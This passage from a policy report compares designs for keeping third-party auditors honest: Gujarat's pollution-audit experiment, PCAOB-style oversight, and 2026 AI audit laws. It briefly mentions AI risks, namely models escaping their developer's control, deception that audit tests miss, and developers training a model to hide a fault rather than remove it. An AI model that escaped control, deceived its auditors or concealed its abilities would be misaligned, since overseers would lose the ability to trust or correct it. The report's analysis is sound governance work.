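About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, reports an overall reduction of 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish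 from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many stayed above the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or ordered a plant's utilities cut off in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times.

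### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that some parts would fail alone. A higher fee without checks could just increase the auditor's profit. Backchecks would be less effective if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of measuring might still invent readings.

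Bonuses for accuracy were added a year later, and when they began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This is only weak evidence that the bonuses had an effect, because the researchers did not assign them at random and something else that changed that year could have contributed.

Gujarat's regulator later adopted much of the package. In 2015 it introduced software across the state that assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. Plants pay a fixed price, and academic auditors recheck the work. 3ie funded the evaluation, and its *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* attributes the reform partly to the courts already supervising pollution control, and to industry, auditors and the regulator all agreeing that the old system did not work. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives figures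 on whether auditors stayed accurate after the experiment. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect could fade, for example if auditors began to collude with the people who recheck their work.

### Evidence from factories, bonds and town halls

Companies that buy from factories abroad often use outside auditors to check for problems such as unsafe conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer paid. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had visited the supplier before, and when the team had less training or experience. Who paid was not random, so better-run suppliers may have been more willing to pay for their own audits.

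Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

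Italy provides evidence on random assignment without the other changes made in Gujarat. Mayors used to choose the auditors of their towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced this with random assignment, which began in each town when the sitting auditor's term expired, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) used the staggered start to compare towns before and after the change. Towns with randomly assigned auditors improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they collected more tax.

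The improvement was larger where mayors had probably had the most influence over their auditors. It was also larger where the new auditor had more expertise, which suggests that independence helps less if the auditor does not understand the accounts. A lottery among all registered auditors could replace a compliant expert with an independent auditor who lacks experience.

### What carries over to AI

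A chimney is easier to recheck than most AI systems. If a second auditor calculates a hiring tool's impact ratio from the same data and gets a different answer, someone has made an error. But if two auditors disagree about whether a model might sabotage its developer, neither is necessarily careless or dishonest. Paying auditors for accuracy could then reward them for guessing what the second team will conclude.

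Backchecks also work better when each auditor does many audits. A Gujarati auditor who falsified reports on ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a backcheck, would have had about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding backchecks on all ten. At the same rate, an AI auditor who did two audits a year and falsified both would have a 64% chance (0.8²). With so few audits, a supervisor would have to recheck most of them to deter falsification.

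Gujarat's regulator could also shut a plant down, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports may lead to less change where a bad result has no legal consequence, as under New York's hiring law. The general finding about incentives probably applies to AI auditing better than the size of the effects does.

*Outsider Oversight* finds similar problems in AI audits. Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, helped its auditors decide which questions to ask, in what they called a "cooperative audit". HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit. The paper recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor.

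The paper also compares ten American systems of third-party oversight, from organic labels to nursing homes. In six, the auditee chooses and pays a private auditor. In the other four, a regulator chooses the auditors, which are public bodies. None of the ten has a regulator that assigns private auditors, as Gujarat's does, so AI regulators would have few American examples to copy.

### Four ways to loosen the tie

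| Measure | Pressure it reduces | Evidence | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The auditee cannot reward leniency with the next contract | Good results in Italy, and in Gujarat as part of a package | The regulator may have interests of its own |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | The auditee cannot pay more for a better report | Good results in Gujarat, but only as part of the package | An auditee that still chooses can pick a lenient auditor |
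| Rotation | Auditors have less time to grow close to a client | Mixed | The auditee may choose the successor |
| A ban on selling consulting to auditees | Auditors have no other sales to protect | Mostly favourable | The auditor still wants the next audit |

Assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund complement each other. If the fund pays but the company chooses the auditor, lenient auditors still get more work. If a regulator assigns the auditor but doesn't fix the fee, the auditor can demand extra money for a favorable report, because the company cannot go elsewhere.

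A regulator that chooses auditors also needs limits on its power. In August 2025 India adopted national rules that assign private environmental auditors to projects at random. When an auditor and a government official disagree, however, the official's report prevails, subject to written reasons and a senior official's approval. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students, objects that this reduces private audits to advice and does not address bias when the government owns the polluter. The rules also do not require anyone to publish the audit reports, so the public may never learn of a disagreement.

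Rotating auditors has the weakest support. Gujarat's three-year limit was already in force when auditors were falsifying so many readings. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study that found few benefits from rotating the lead partner on financial audits, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change, perhaps because the new partner noticed errors the previous one had missed. Research on food inspections shows that inspectors who frequently visit a site learn more about it but are also easier to pressure or bribe.

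Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after overstating its profits by $1.5 billion, is the usual warning against auditors selling consulting to the companies they audit. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from Enron and feared losing a lucrative client. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study that found lower-quality audits where clients were willing to buy other services later. Another study found that consultants recommended higher pay for chief executives when they also sold them other services. But one finding was that accounting firms with more to sell did not write worse expert reports for companies facing takeovers, though they may have charged less for the reports.

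The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers already ban such consulting. A wider ban would cost AI auditors income, because several New York auditors' clients also bought help with managing their data. Audit fees would probably have to rise to replace that income, or small audit firms might leave the market.

### Anthropic's proposal for pooled funding

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating frontier developers, written mainly for the American government. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would have to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a fund that the industry pays into, so that they do not depend on any single developer.

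The framework also addresses "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the most generous evaluator. Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Other possible safeguards include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods during which former evaluators could not work for a developer.

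These ideas resemble Gujarat's assignment and central payment of auditors, and the ratings would help keep inexperienced evaluators out of the lottery. But Anthropic proposes pooled funding and random assignment only as options, so a developer could still choose and pay its evaluator. The proposal also has no equivalent of the backchecks, so an evaluator rated on its public reasoning might score well with a persuasive report on tests it ran badly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes two other 2026 proposals, an Illinois bill and a federal draft, under which developers hire their own auditors.

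A pooled fund would have to settle who finances it and who controls it, which Duflo and colleagues did not test. Their pool was money raised for the study, not a levy on the plants. If developers financed an AI fund and also controlled its board, they could keep all evaluators' budgets small without favouring any one company. Government money would avoid this but would expose evaluators to budget cuts.

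Someone must also set the fee. Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit is a rough guide. A fund that paid half of that would risk repeating Gujarat's old problem, in which auditors could profit only by skipping some of the work.

### Too few auditors to assign or rotate

Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the California committee quotes. The groups were opposing an audit bill, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but Brundage and colleagues also think qualified people are scarce.

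Strict conflict rules make the shortage worse. India's 2025 rules bar auditors from any project to which they or their firm have personal, financial or professional links, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Suppose only four organisations were qualified to audit a frontier developer, but one had advised the developer, another employed its former staff and a third had reached its rotation limit. The random draw could then select only the fourth. The developer would know its next auditor in advance, and that auditor would know nobody could replace it.

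A supervisor could exclude individuals from an audit instead of whole organisations. If an evaluator used to work for the developer, their colleagues would do the audit without them. This keeps more organisations available but relies on them to keep excluded staff properly separated from the audit.

Rotation is especially disruptive to deep audits, because an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-3 audit to take several years. Replacing the auditor every year would make such an audit impossible. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors have to put a lot of effort into learning about a client. A supervisor could also replace only part of the team each year, so that newcomers learn from people who know the systems.

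Even with a central fund, many AI auditors will hope to work for developers later or will depend on them for research access. The Gujarat results are mildly encouraging, since the firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly where they had been assigned, even though they still sold audits to ordinary plants. But those firms had hundreds of possible clients, while there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator who angers one risks a much larger share of future work.

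### Protection for unwelcome findings

Researchers who audit a system without the company's permission risk a lawsuit. *Outsider Oversight* describes how Facebook sent a cease-and-desist demand to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and how Instagram threatened legal action against AlgorithmWatch, a German group. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, subpoenaed civil-society critics. Companies can argue that researchers have violated privacy, intellectual property or a website's terms of use. In the United States they can also invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, against researchers who collect data automatically. Even a weak case can stop a small organisation that cannot afford to defend itself.

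Auditors under contract have permission to audit the system, but the contract may forbid publication or let the company review the report first. The company can also end the work early. Assigning auditors for a fixed term prevents this. In Gujarat, for example, plants could not dismiss the auditors assigned to them.

Anthropic proposes that evaluators keep confidential information secret but otherwise be generally free to publish, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. It also wants to ban retaliation against people who report in good faith to the authorities. These protections might not stop a developer from suing over a published report. The issue is contested, and Anthropic itself has reportedly tried to control what embedded evaluators publish.

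*Outsider Oversight* suggests using professional standards to define when an auditor can be held liable. An auditor who followed the standards would have legal protection, while one who sold a company's secrets to a competitor or handled its data carelessly could lose their credentials. A developer could still claim that an embarrassing finding reveals a trade secret, so someone independent of the developer would need the power to decide whether it does, before the report is out of date.

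## Central bodies that license and supervise auditors

Someone other than the developer or the auditor should assign auditors, settle disputes over trade secrets and punish careless work. Many countries have a central body that does such work for financial auditing, and researchers have studied the American one in detail. Proposals for AI auditing borrow from it to different degrees.

### Six jobs and what they require

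| Job | Staff | Powers | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set audit standards | Technical experts; people who represent those affected by AI | Authority to make auditors follow the standards | Past audits, incidents and new research |
| License auditors | Examiners who can judge technical skill | Power to refuse or withdraw a licence | Auditors' qualifications, finances and ties to developers |
| Inspect audits | Experienced auditors | A right to see auditors' working papers | The evidence behind each conclusion |
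| Investigate failures | Engineers, investigators and lawyers | Power to demand documents and testimony | Incident reports and logs from before the failure |
| Publish results | People who can tell a trade secret from bad news | A right to publish over an objection | Inspection findings and a register of audits |
| Discipline auditors | Lawyers; a panel separate from the investigators | Fines, suspensions and bans | The investigators' file |

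A body can do some of these jobs without the others, and many standards bodies never inspect anyone. Inspecting auditors would be harder in AI than in accounting. A financial auditor keeps copies of the evidence, but an AI auditor who worked on a developer's own computers may keep only the conclusions. An inspector would then need access to the developer's systems to check the work, so the law would have to bind developers as well as auditors.

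### The American precedent

Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another's work. After a series of accounting scandals, including Enron's, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board sets audit standards, inspects firms and brings disciplinary cases. It is a non-profit corporation, not a government agency, although the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its budget (PCAOB, 2025). Most of its money comes from an annual fee on public companies and broker-dealers, so it does not depend on the auditors it inspects.

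The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and every three years if they audit fewer. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. They also review how the firm controls quality. The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, but by law it must keep its criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

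### Whether inspections improved audits

*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) tested whether investors trusted company accounts more after the PCAOB began inspecting auditors. It measured how far share prices moved when companies announced profits above or below expectations, because the same surprise should move the price further if investors find the figures more believable. The PCAOB inspected the largest American auditors first, so the study compared their clients with foreign companies on American stock exchanges, whose auditors the board had not yet inspected.

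The price response grew by almost 20%, so a surprise that used to raise a share price by 1% would raise it by about 1.2%. Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect around the same time and could explain some of the increase. But the response grew by a similar amount among clients of small auditors, whose first inspections were spread over three years and mostly did not coincide with the Act's other rules.

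Investors' trust is indirect evidence, because investors can be wrong about audits. Gipper had also been a research fellow at the PCAOB, and Leuz had been an adviser there. Foreign auditors provide a more direct test, because some governments have barred the board's inspectors from their countries. Auditors the board could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors it could not inspect.

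Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that audit clients did not regard the inspection reports as a valuable signal of quality. Outside the United States, however, *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* found that companies responded to a report with no deficiencies for their auditor by raising additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increasing investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. AI auditing is in a similar position, because people who read an AI audit have few other ways to judge the auditor.

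Other countries set up similar bodies. Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards*, using data from 2000 to 2019. Amsterdam Business School's *Auditing the auditors*, an interview with one of the researchers, reports that audit quality improved after countries set up these boards. There was some evidence that the effect depended on a board's design, including whether it disclosed its findings and could enforce its rules. The school's later summary, *How jurisdictions oversee auditors* (2026), more cautiously reports only "some evidence" of an improvement.

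### What inspectors miss

Hanlon and Shroff surveyed 170 inspectors from 20 countries for *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (2022). Most believed that auditors often changed their procedures after an inspection, mainly because oversight boards could publish findings and punish firms. But they also believed that auditors occasionally "fixed" closed files before inspectors arrived and, in rare cases, obtained confidential information about coming inspections. Inspectors have a reason to think their work matters, so their reports of these problems may be more reliable than their belief that inspections change what auditors do.

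KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB, obtained the board's secret list of audits due for inspection, and revised its work on some of them. In 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training tests. A supervisor of AI auditors could require them to keep tamper-evident records, which would expose changes to a closed file. Such records would not stop an auditor from finding out in advance which audits will be inspected and taking more care with those.

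Gipper and colleagues cite critics who called the PCAOB slow and secretive, and others who complained that its inspections added paperwork more than they improved audits. The harshest version of this criticism is hard to defend given the studies above, but those studies do not compare the PCAOB's benefits with its full cost.

### A weakened board in 2026

The PCAOB's independence has proved fragile. In 2025 the board survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). It cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million and planned to shrink its staff from 864 to 817. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* adds that the chair's salary fell by 52% and other members' salaries by 42%. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* links the cuts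 to pressure from the SEC. The 2027 budget is lower again, at $350 million.

The SEC also replaced the board's leadership. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the firms the board inspects (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The board has since proposed to drop a rule requiring the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) describes a plan to close the office that represented investors.

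Not all of these changes suggest weaker supervision. The board created five specialist enforcement units in November (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). It also plans to find audit failures faster and to concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The focus on financial damage would suit AI badly, because an auditor might skip the tests for a rare and catastrophic failure on ten models, and the supervisor would have no damage to show until one of them failed.

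### A board that keeps revising its guidance

Manheim and colleagues want a standing AI audit standards board because they expect any fixed standard to go out of date. They argue that a safety standard for ChatGPT as first released would have been insufficient by the end of 2023, since OpenAI had by then replaced the underlying model and added image generation. The risk can also change while the model stays the same. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT combined several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Earlier audits had not tested for this because nobody had used the models that way.

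Fixed tests can also be gamed. If the questions are public, a developer may train the model on them, deliberately or by accident. If the standard sets a numerical limit and safety costs money, the developer has a reason to do only enough to meet it. For example, a hiring tool's vendor might raise its impact ratio from 0.70 to the required 0.80 and stop there.

The proposed board would resemble the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which Manheim and colleagues cite as a model because it issues guidance when new accounting questions arise. The board could change its detailed rules while keeping the broad principles behind them. It would issue separate guidance for testing a system, examining the company's governance and judging a particular use. A model that designs dental implants, for example, would face stricter checks than one that makes pictures for online games.

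Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to report dangerous faults even when the developer repairs them during the audit, because a developer can train a model to stop showing a fault without removing the ability behind it, and because other companies learn nothing from a secret repair. This is stricter than the PCAOB's rule on quality controls, which keeps faults secret if they are repaired quickly. They would also make confidentiality agreements public, so that readers know what an auditor may not discuss. A board could require this of everyone, whereas a single auditor who insisted on it might lose the contract.

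The proposal does not settle how much power the board would have. Manheim and colleagues leave its funding and structure to a coalition of companies, auditors and governments, which would also decide whether the board should accredit auditors or only publish standards. They argue in one passage that audits should supply facts and leave requirements to lawmakers, but in another they want standards bodies to define tests that a model must pass before its developer may continue. A board that can halt a release needs legal powers and an appeals procedure, while one that only gives guidance could start work without new legislation.

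### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues make a more detailed proposal. Their PCAOB-style body would set baseline standards for frontier AI auditors, accredit them, check their work and publish analysis of the market. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, impose fines or refer serious violations for enforcement. The government would give final approval to its standards, but the body would be a non-profit outside government, partly so that it could pay enough to hire experts. The PCAOB's recent pay cuts show that whoever approves the budget can take this advantage away.

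The supervisor could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This resembles the surprise rechecks in Gujarat, except that two careful AI auditors may disagree. Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Those measurements would help the supervisor tell negligence from ordinary disagreement. If careful auditors differ on a question a third of the time, one contrary result is poor grounds for revoking a licence.

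Accreditation would have a basic tier and endorsements for specialties such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Experts without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, and academics could train as part-time auditors. Brundage and colleagues hope this would enlarge the profession quickly without letting in people who cannot do the work.

They would also protect auditors who follow best practice from lawsuits, since a small firm that fears a ruinous claim may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But they warn against leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable for a harm the audit should have covered. Until a legislature creates the supervisor, they want companies, philanthropists and insurers to pay for independent ratings of audits, with public reports at least every quarter.

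### Regulatory markets

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark would give private bodies a larger role. They set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one but could choose which, and the regulators would compete on price and efficiency.

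For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. A licensed regulator could require its clients to share driving data, and could then search the data for dangerous behaviour and order changes. If its clients' cars crash too often, the government can restrict, suspend or revoke its licence.

Hadfield and Clark argue that current AI rules lack technical detail and democratic control. Canada's toy rules limit how fast a flame may spread along a doll's outer fabric, but ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide what counts as fair AI. Engineers can decide how to stop a boiler from exploding because everyone agrees on that goal, but how much unequal treatment to accept is a political question. In a regulatory market, elected governments would set that limit, and private regulators would compete to find the best way to test whether AI systems meet it.

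They doubt that governments can develop the tests themselves. China is a partial counterexample. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that already requires generative models to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of permitted ones. Chinese officials set these precise limits quickly, but the tests are the fixed kind that Manheim and colleagues expect developers to game. Hadfield and Clark also say the effect on the systems' quality is unknown.

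This design works better for accident rates than for rare catastrophes. For the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark suggest that an expert group license companies to attack the model's safeguards. The group would ask whether a company's work "warrants high confidence that a model is not vulnerable" to such misuse. Biological attacks are rare, so several years without one would reveal little, and the experts would have to judge the company's methods. Brundage and colleagues' inspectors would do something similar, so the two designs differ less for catastrophic risks than for everyday ones.

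The market could also work across borders. In one example, seven private regulators check face-recognition software. Three examine the training data, three test the software's results, and one uses jury-like panels. Each country licenses only the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company hires one that is licensed where it wants to sell. The United States and China could take part without agreeing on a common standard.

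### How the three designs compare

| | Audit standards board | Auditor of auditors | Regulatory market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can revise guidance at any time, if its members agree | Can update practices under lasting goals, but government approves the standards | Private regulators can change their methods quickly; official goals change more slowly |
| Expertise | Draws on industry, auditors, governments and the public | Hires its own experts at competitive pay | Sits mostly in private firms, though government needs enough to judge them |
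| Accountability | Not yet decided | Answers to government for its standards | Private regulators answer to government for their licences and to clients for their contracts |
| When a verified system fails | Revises its guidance; other consequences undecided | Investigates the auditor and can fine it or withdraw accreditation | Government can suspend or revoke the private regulator's licence |

Revoking an auditor's licence may be difficult. Suppose three licensed firms audit five frontier developers, and the firm that audits three of them approves a model that then causes serious harm. If that firm loses its licence, the other two must take on three large audits at once, so the government may prefer to keep a bad auditor. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each firm's market share and making it easy for developers to switch auditors, but they accept that competition is hard to sustain when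 only two or three companies develop a type of AI.

Punishing the auditor also leaves the failed system in use. Someone still needs the power to make the developer repair or withdraw it, and only some versions of these proposals give anyone that power.

### The benefits of centralisation

A single supervisor can apply the same standard to every auditor, so an auditor cannot win clients by adopting a looser one. It can also employ specialists whom small audit firms and city agencies such as New York's DCWP could not afford.

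A supervisor would also keep track of how audits fail. If one auditor finds that a common test misses a certain kind of deception, a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from telling others. A central body that reads many audits could warn other auditors without naming the developer. It would not need to license anyone to do this. A clearinghouse for audit results, one of the options Manheim and colleagues mention, might provide much of the same benefit for less money and with less political resistance.

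### Who might capture the supervisor

A supervisor can come to serve the industry it oversees, because that industry has most of the experts, the information and the well-paid jobs. Brundage and colleagues would reserve a significant share of the board's seats for people from outside both AI and auditing. This would help limit industry influence, although outsiders may still rely on industry experts to explain what they are voting on.

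A second danger is pressure from the government, as the PCAOB's recent history suggests. Brundage and colleagues propose drawing money from several sources and letting several governments appoint and remove board members. No single government could then replace the whole board, whereas the SEC can replace the PCAOB's. But governments that disagree about AI may deadlock the board, and any of them could stop recognising its decisions.

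The World Bank's *Audit Oversight to Enhance Trust and Transparency in Corporate Financial Statements* (2019) lists weak institutions, shortages of money and skill, and compromised boards among the obstacles to audit oversight in developing countries. It suggests considering whether to place an audit supervisor inside an existing regulator. That could reduce the number of staff needed, but the supervisor would then depend on how well the regulator fares.

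### One mistake repeated by every auditor

If a supervisor approves a test with a blind spot, every auditor who uses it may miss the same fault. Suppose each of five auditors has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If they use different methods and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five use the same flawed test, that chance could be as high as 30%.

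This comparison overstates the benefit of decentralisation, however, because most developers would hire one auditor, not five. If that auditor uses the worst of the five methods, the four better ones used elsewhere do not help the developer's users. Variety helps when several auditors examine the same system or share their discoveries, and both require some coordination. A supervisor could therefore set common goals, allow different methods and occasionally have a second team audit the same system with a different method. Brundage and colleagues give auditors some freedom to choose their methods, and regulatory markets depend on such variety.

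### Scarce experts and small firms

A single body is unlikely to know enough about medicine, hiring, policing and frontier models. Manheim and colleagues' separate guidance for systems and uses suggests a division of labour, in which the central body sets rules for auditors' conduct and general testing, and existing regulators decide what is safe in their own fields. For example, a medical regulator would decide how many missed tumours are too many, and the central body would check that the auditor counted them properly. The central body would still have to compete with audit firms for staff, at least at first.

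*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on Hadfield and Clark's idea, predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more of this work. That could ease the shortage, but someone would have to check the agents' conclusions, especially when an agent assesses a model similar to itself.

Licensing can also drive small auditors out. DeFond and Lennox found in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* that more than 600 small auditors left the American market for public-company audits after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They were on average worse than the auditors that stayed, and their former clients received better audits afterwards, which suggests that the tougher rules mainly removed weak firms. But there are far fewer AI auditors, and a new firm with an original method might fail a test designed around established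 methods. The limited roles that Brundage and colleagues propose for unaccredited experts would keep some of that talent available.

### A race to the most lenient verifier

If developers can choose among licensed verifiers, each verifier has a reason to be lenient with its clients. Hadfield and Clark reply that verifiers would compete only on cost, because all must achieve the outcomes that the government requires. But a verifier that exceeds the minimum spends more for no reward, so quality may settle at the minimum. Verifiers would then face the same pressure that Manheim and colleagues expect numerical limits to put on developers.

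Hadfield and Clark's model therefore depends on whether the government can detect poor work by private regulators. They cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, before which government inspectors had repeatedly reported that aviation oversight was inadequate. They argue that supervising perhaps five or ten private regulators is easier than supervising 1,000 AI companies, and that rival regulators would have a reason to expose one that cheated. They concede that their model cannot supply the money or political will for supervision.

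A government could also test verifiers directly by giving each one a copy of a model with hidden faults and comparing how many they find. Verifiers might recognise the test and work harder than usual, so ordinary audits would still need rechecking. Assigning verifiers at random, which worked in Gujarat as part of a larger package, would remove the reward for leniency more directly. But it would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better and cheaper tests, unless the best verifiers received more of the work.

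## American laws and bills on AI auditors in 2026

In 2026 American legislators turned parts of these designs into law. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but nobody supervises the auditors. California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that provide for supervision of auditors but do not generally require anyone to hire one. A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require audits of large developers and licences for the organisations that examine the very largest.

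| | Illinois SB 315 (law) | California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | FRONTIER Act, section 4 (bill) | FRONTIER Act, section 5 (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Companies that choose to have an audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
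| Frequency | Yearly, from 2028 | No schedule | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Criteria | The law's duties, including the developer's own safety framework | California law, or methods that the verifier proposes | The developer's own safety framework | Whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk enough |
| Auditor | Any competent third party without a financial interest | A registered auditor or a designated verification organisation | Any competent third party without a financial interest | A licensed verification organisation |
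| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the client allows | Materials, records, staff and systems | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems |
| Readers of the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | The client | The public and officials, with redactions | The Commerce Department in full; the public with redactions |
| Supervisor of the auditor | None | Government Operations Agency | None | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

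The Illinois measure and the FRONTIER Act apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Both address catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model might do this by helping someone build a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. Neither measure covers the biased hiring decisions that New York City's law addresses.

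### Illinois requires an audit but licenses nobody

Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large developers, and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes on the bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Earlier laws relied instead on what developers wrote about themselves, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

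From 1 January 2028, a covered developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to address ten topics, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The auditor's report must then include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material departures from the rules, the reasons for them, and recommendations
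- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

The framework and the audit become mandatory on the same day, so an auditor in early 2028 would have very little conduct to examine.

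The law specifies which topics a framework must cover but not how strict it must be. It also fines companies that violate their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that passes more than 20% of a set of hacking tests, and another promises to "consider" the results. If both release a model that passes 25%, only the first has clearly violated its framework.

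The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which it also sends to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why. If these officials ask to see the report, the law entitles them only to the redacted version, so neither they nor the public could check the redactions.

Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. It is also about the minimum that Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. The fine alone is therefore a weak reason to pay for a thorough audit, and bad publicity may be a stronger one.

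No public body licenses, registers or inspects the auditors. The law requires them to be competent and to employ or contract with experts in frontier safety. It bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and forbids fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year. The penalties apply to developers, so a careless auditor mainly risks its reputation. Checking an auditor's work afterwards could also be difficult, because the developer may insist that auditors read documents on its premises and take no notes or copies away.

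### California supervises auditors but rarely requires audits

California's SB 813 changed form several times, according to its successive digests. An early version would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member commission that would write a minimum standard and a more demanding "advanced" one.

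The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. On 24 August, legislators removed the commission and the state standards from the bill, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September gives the work to an existing state body, the Government Operations Agency.

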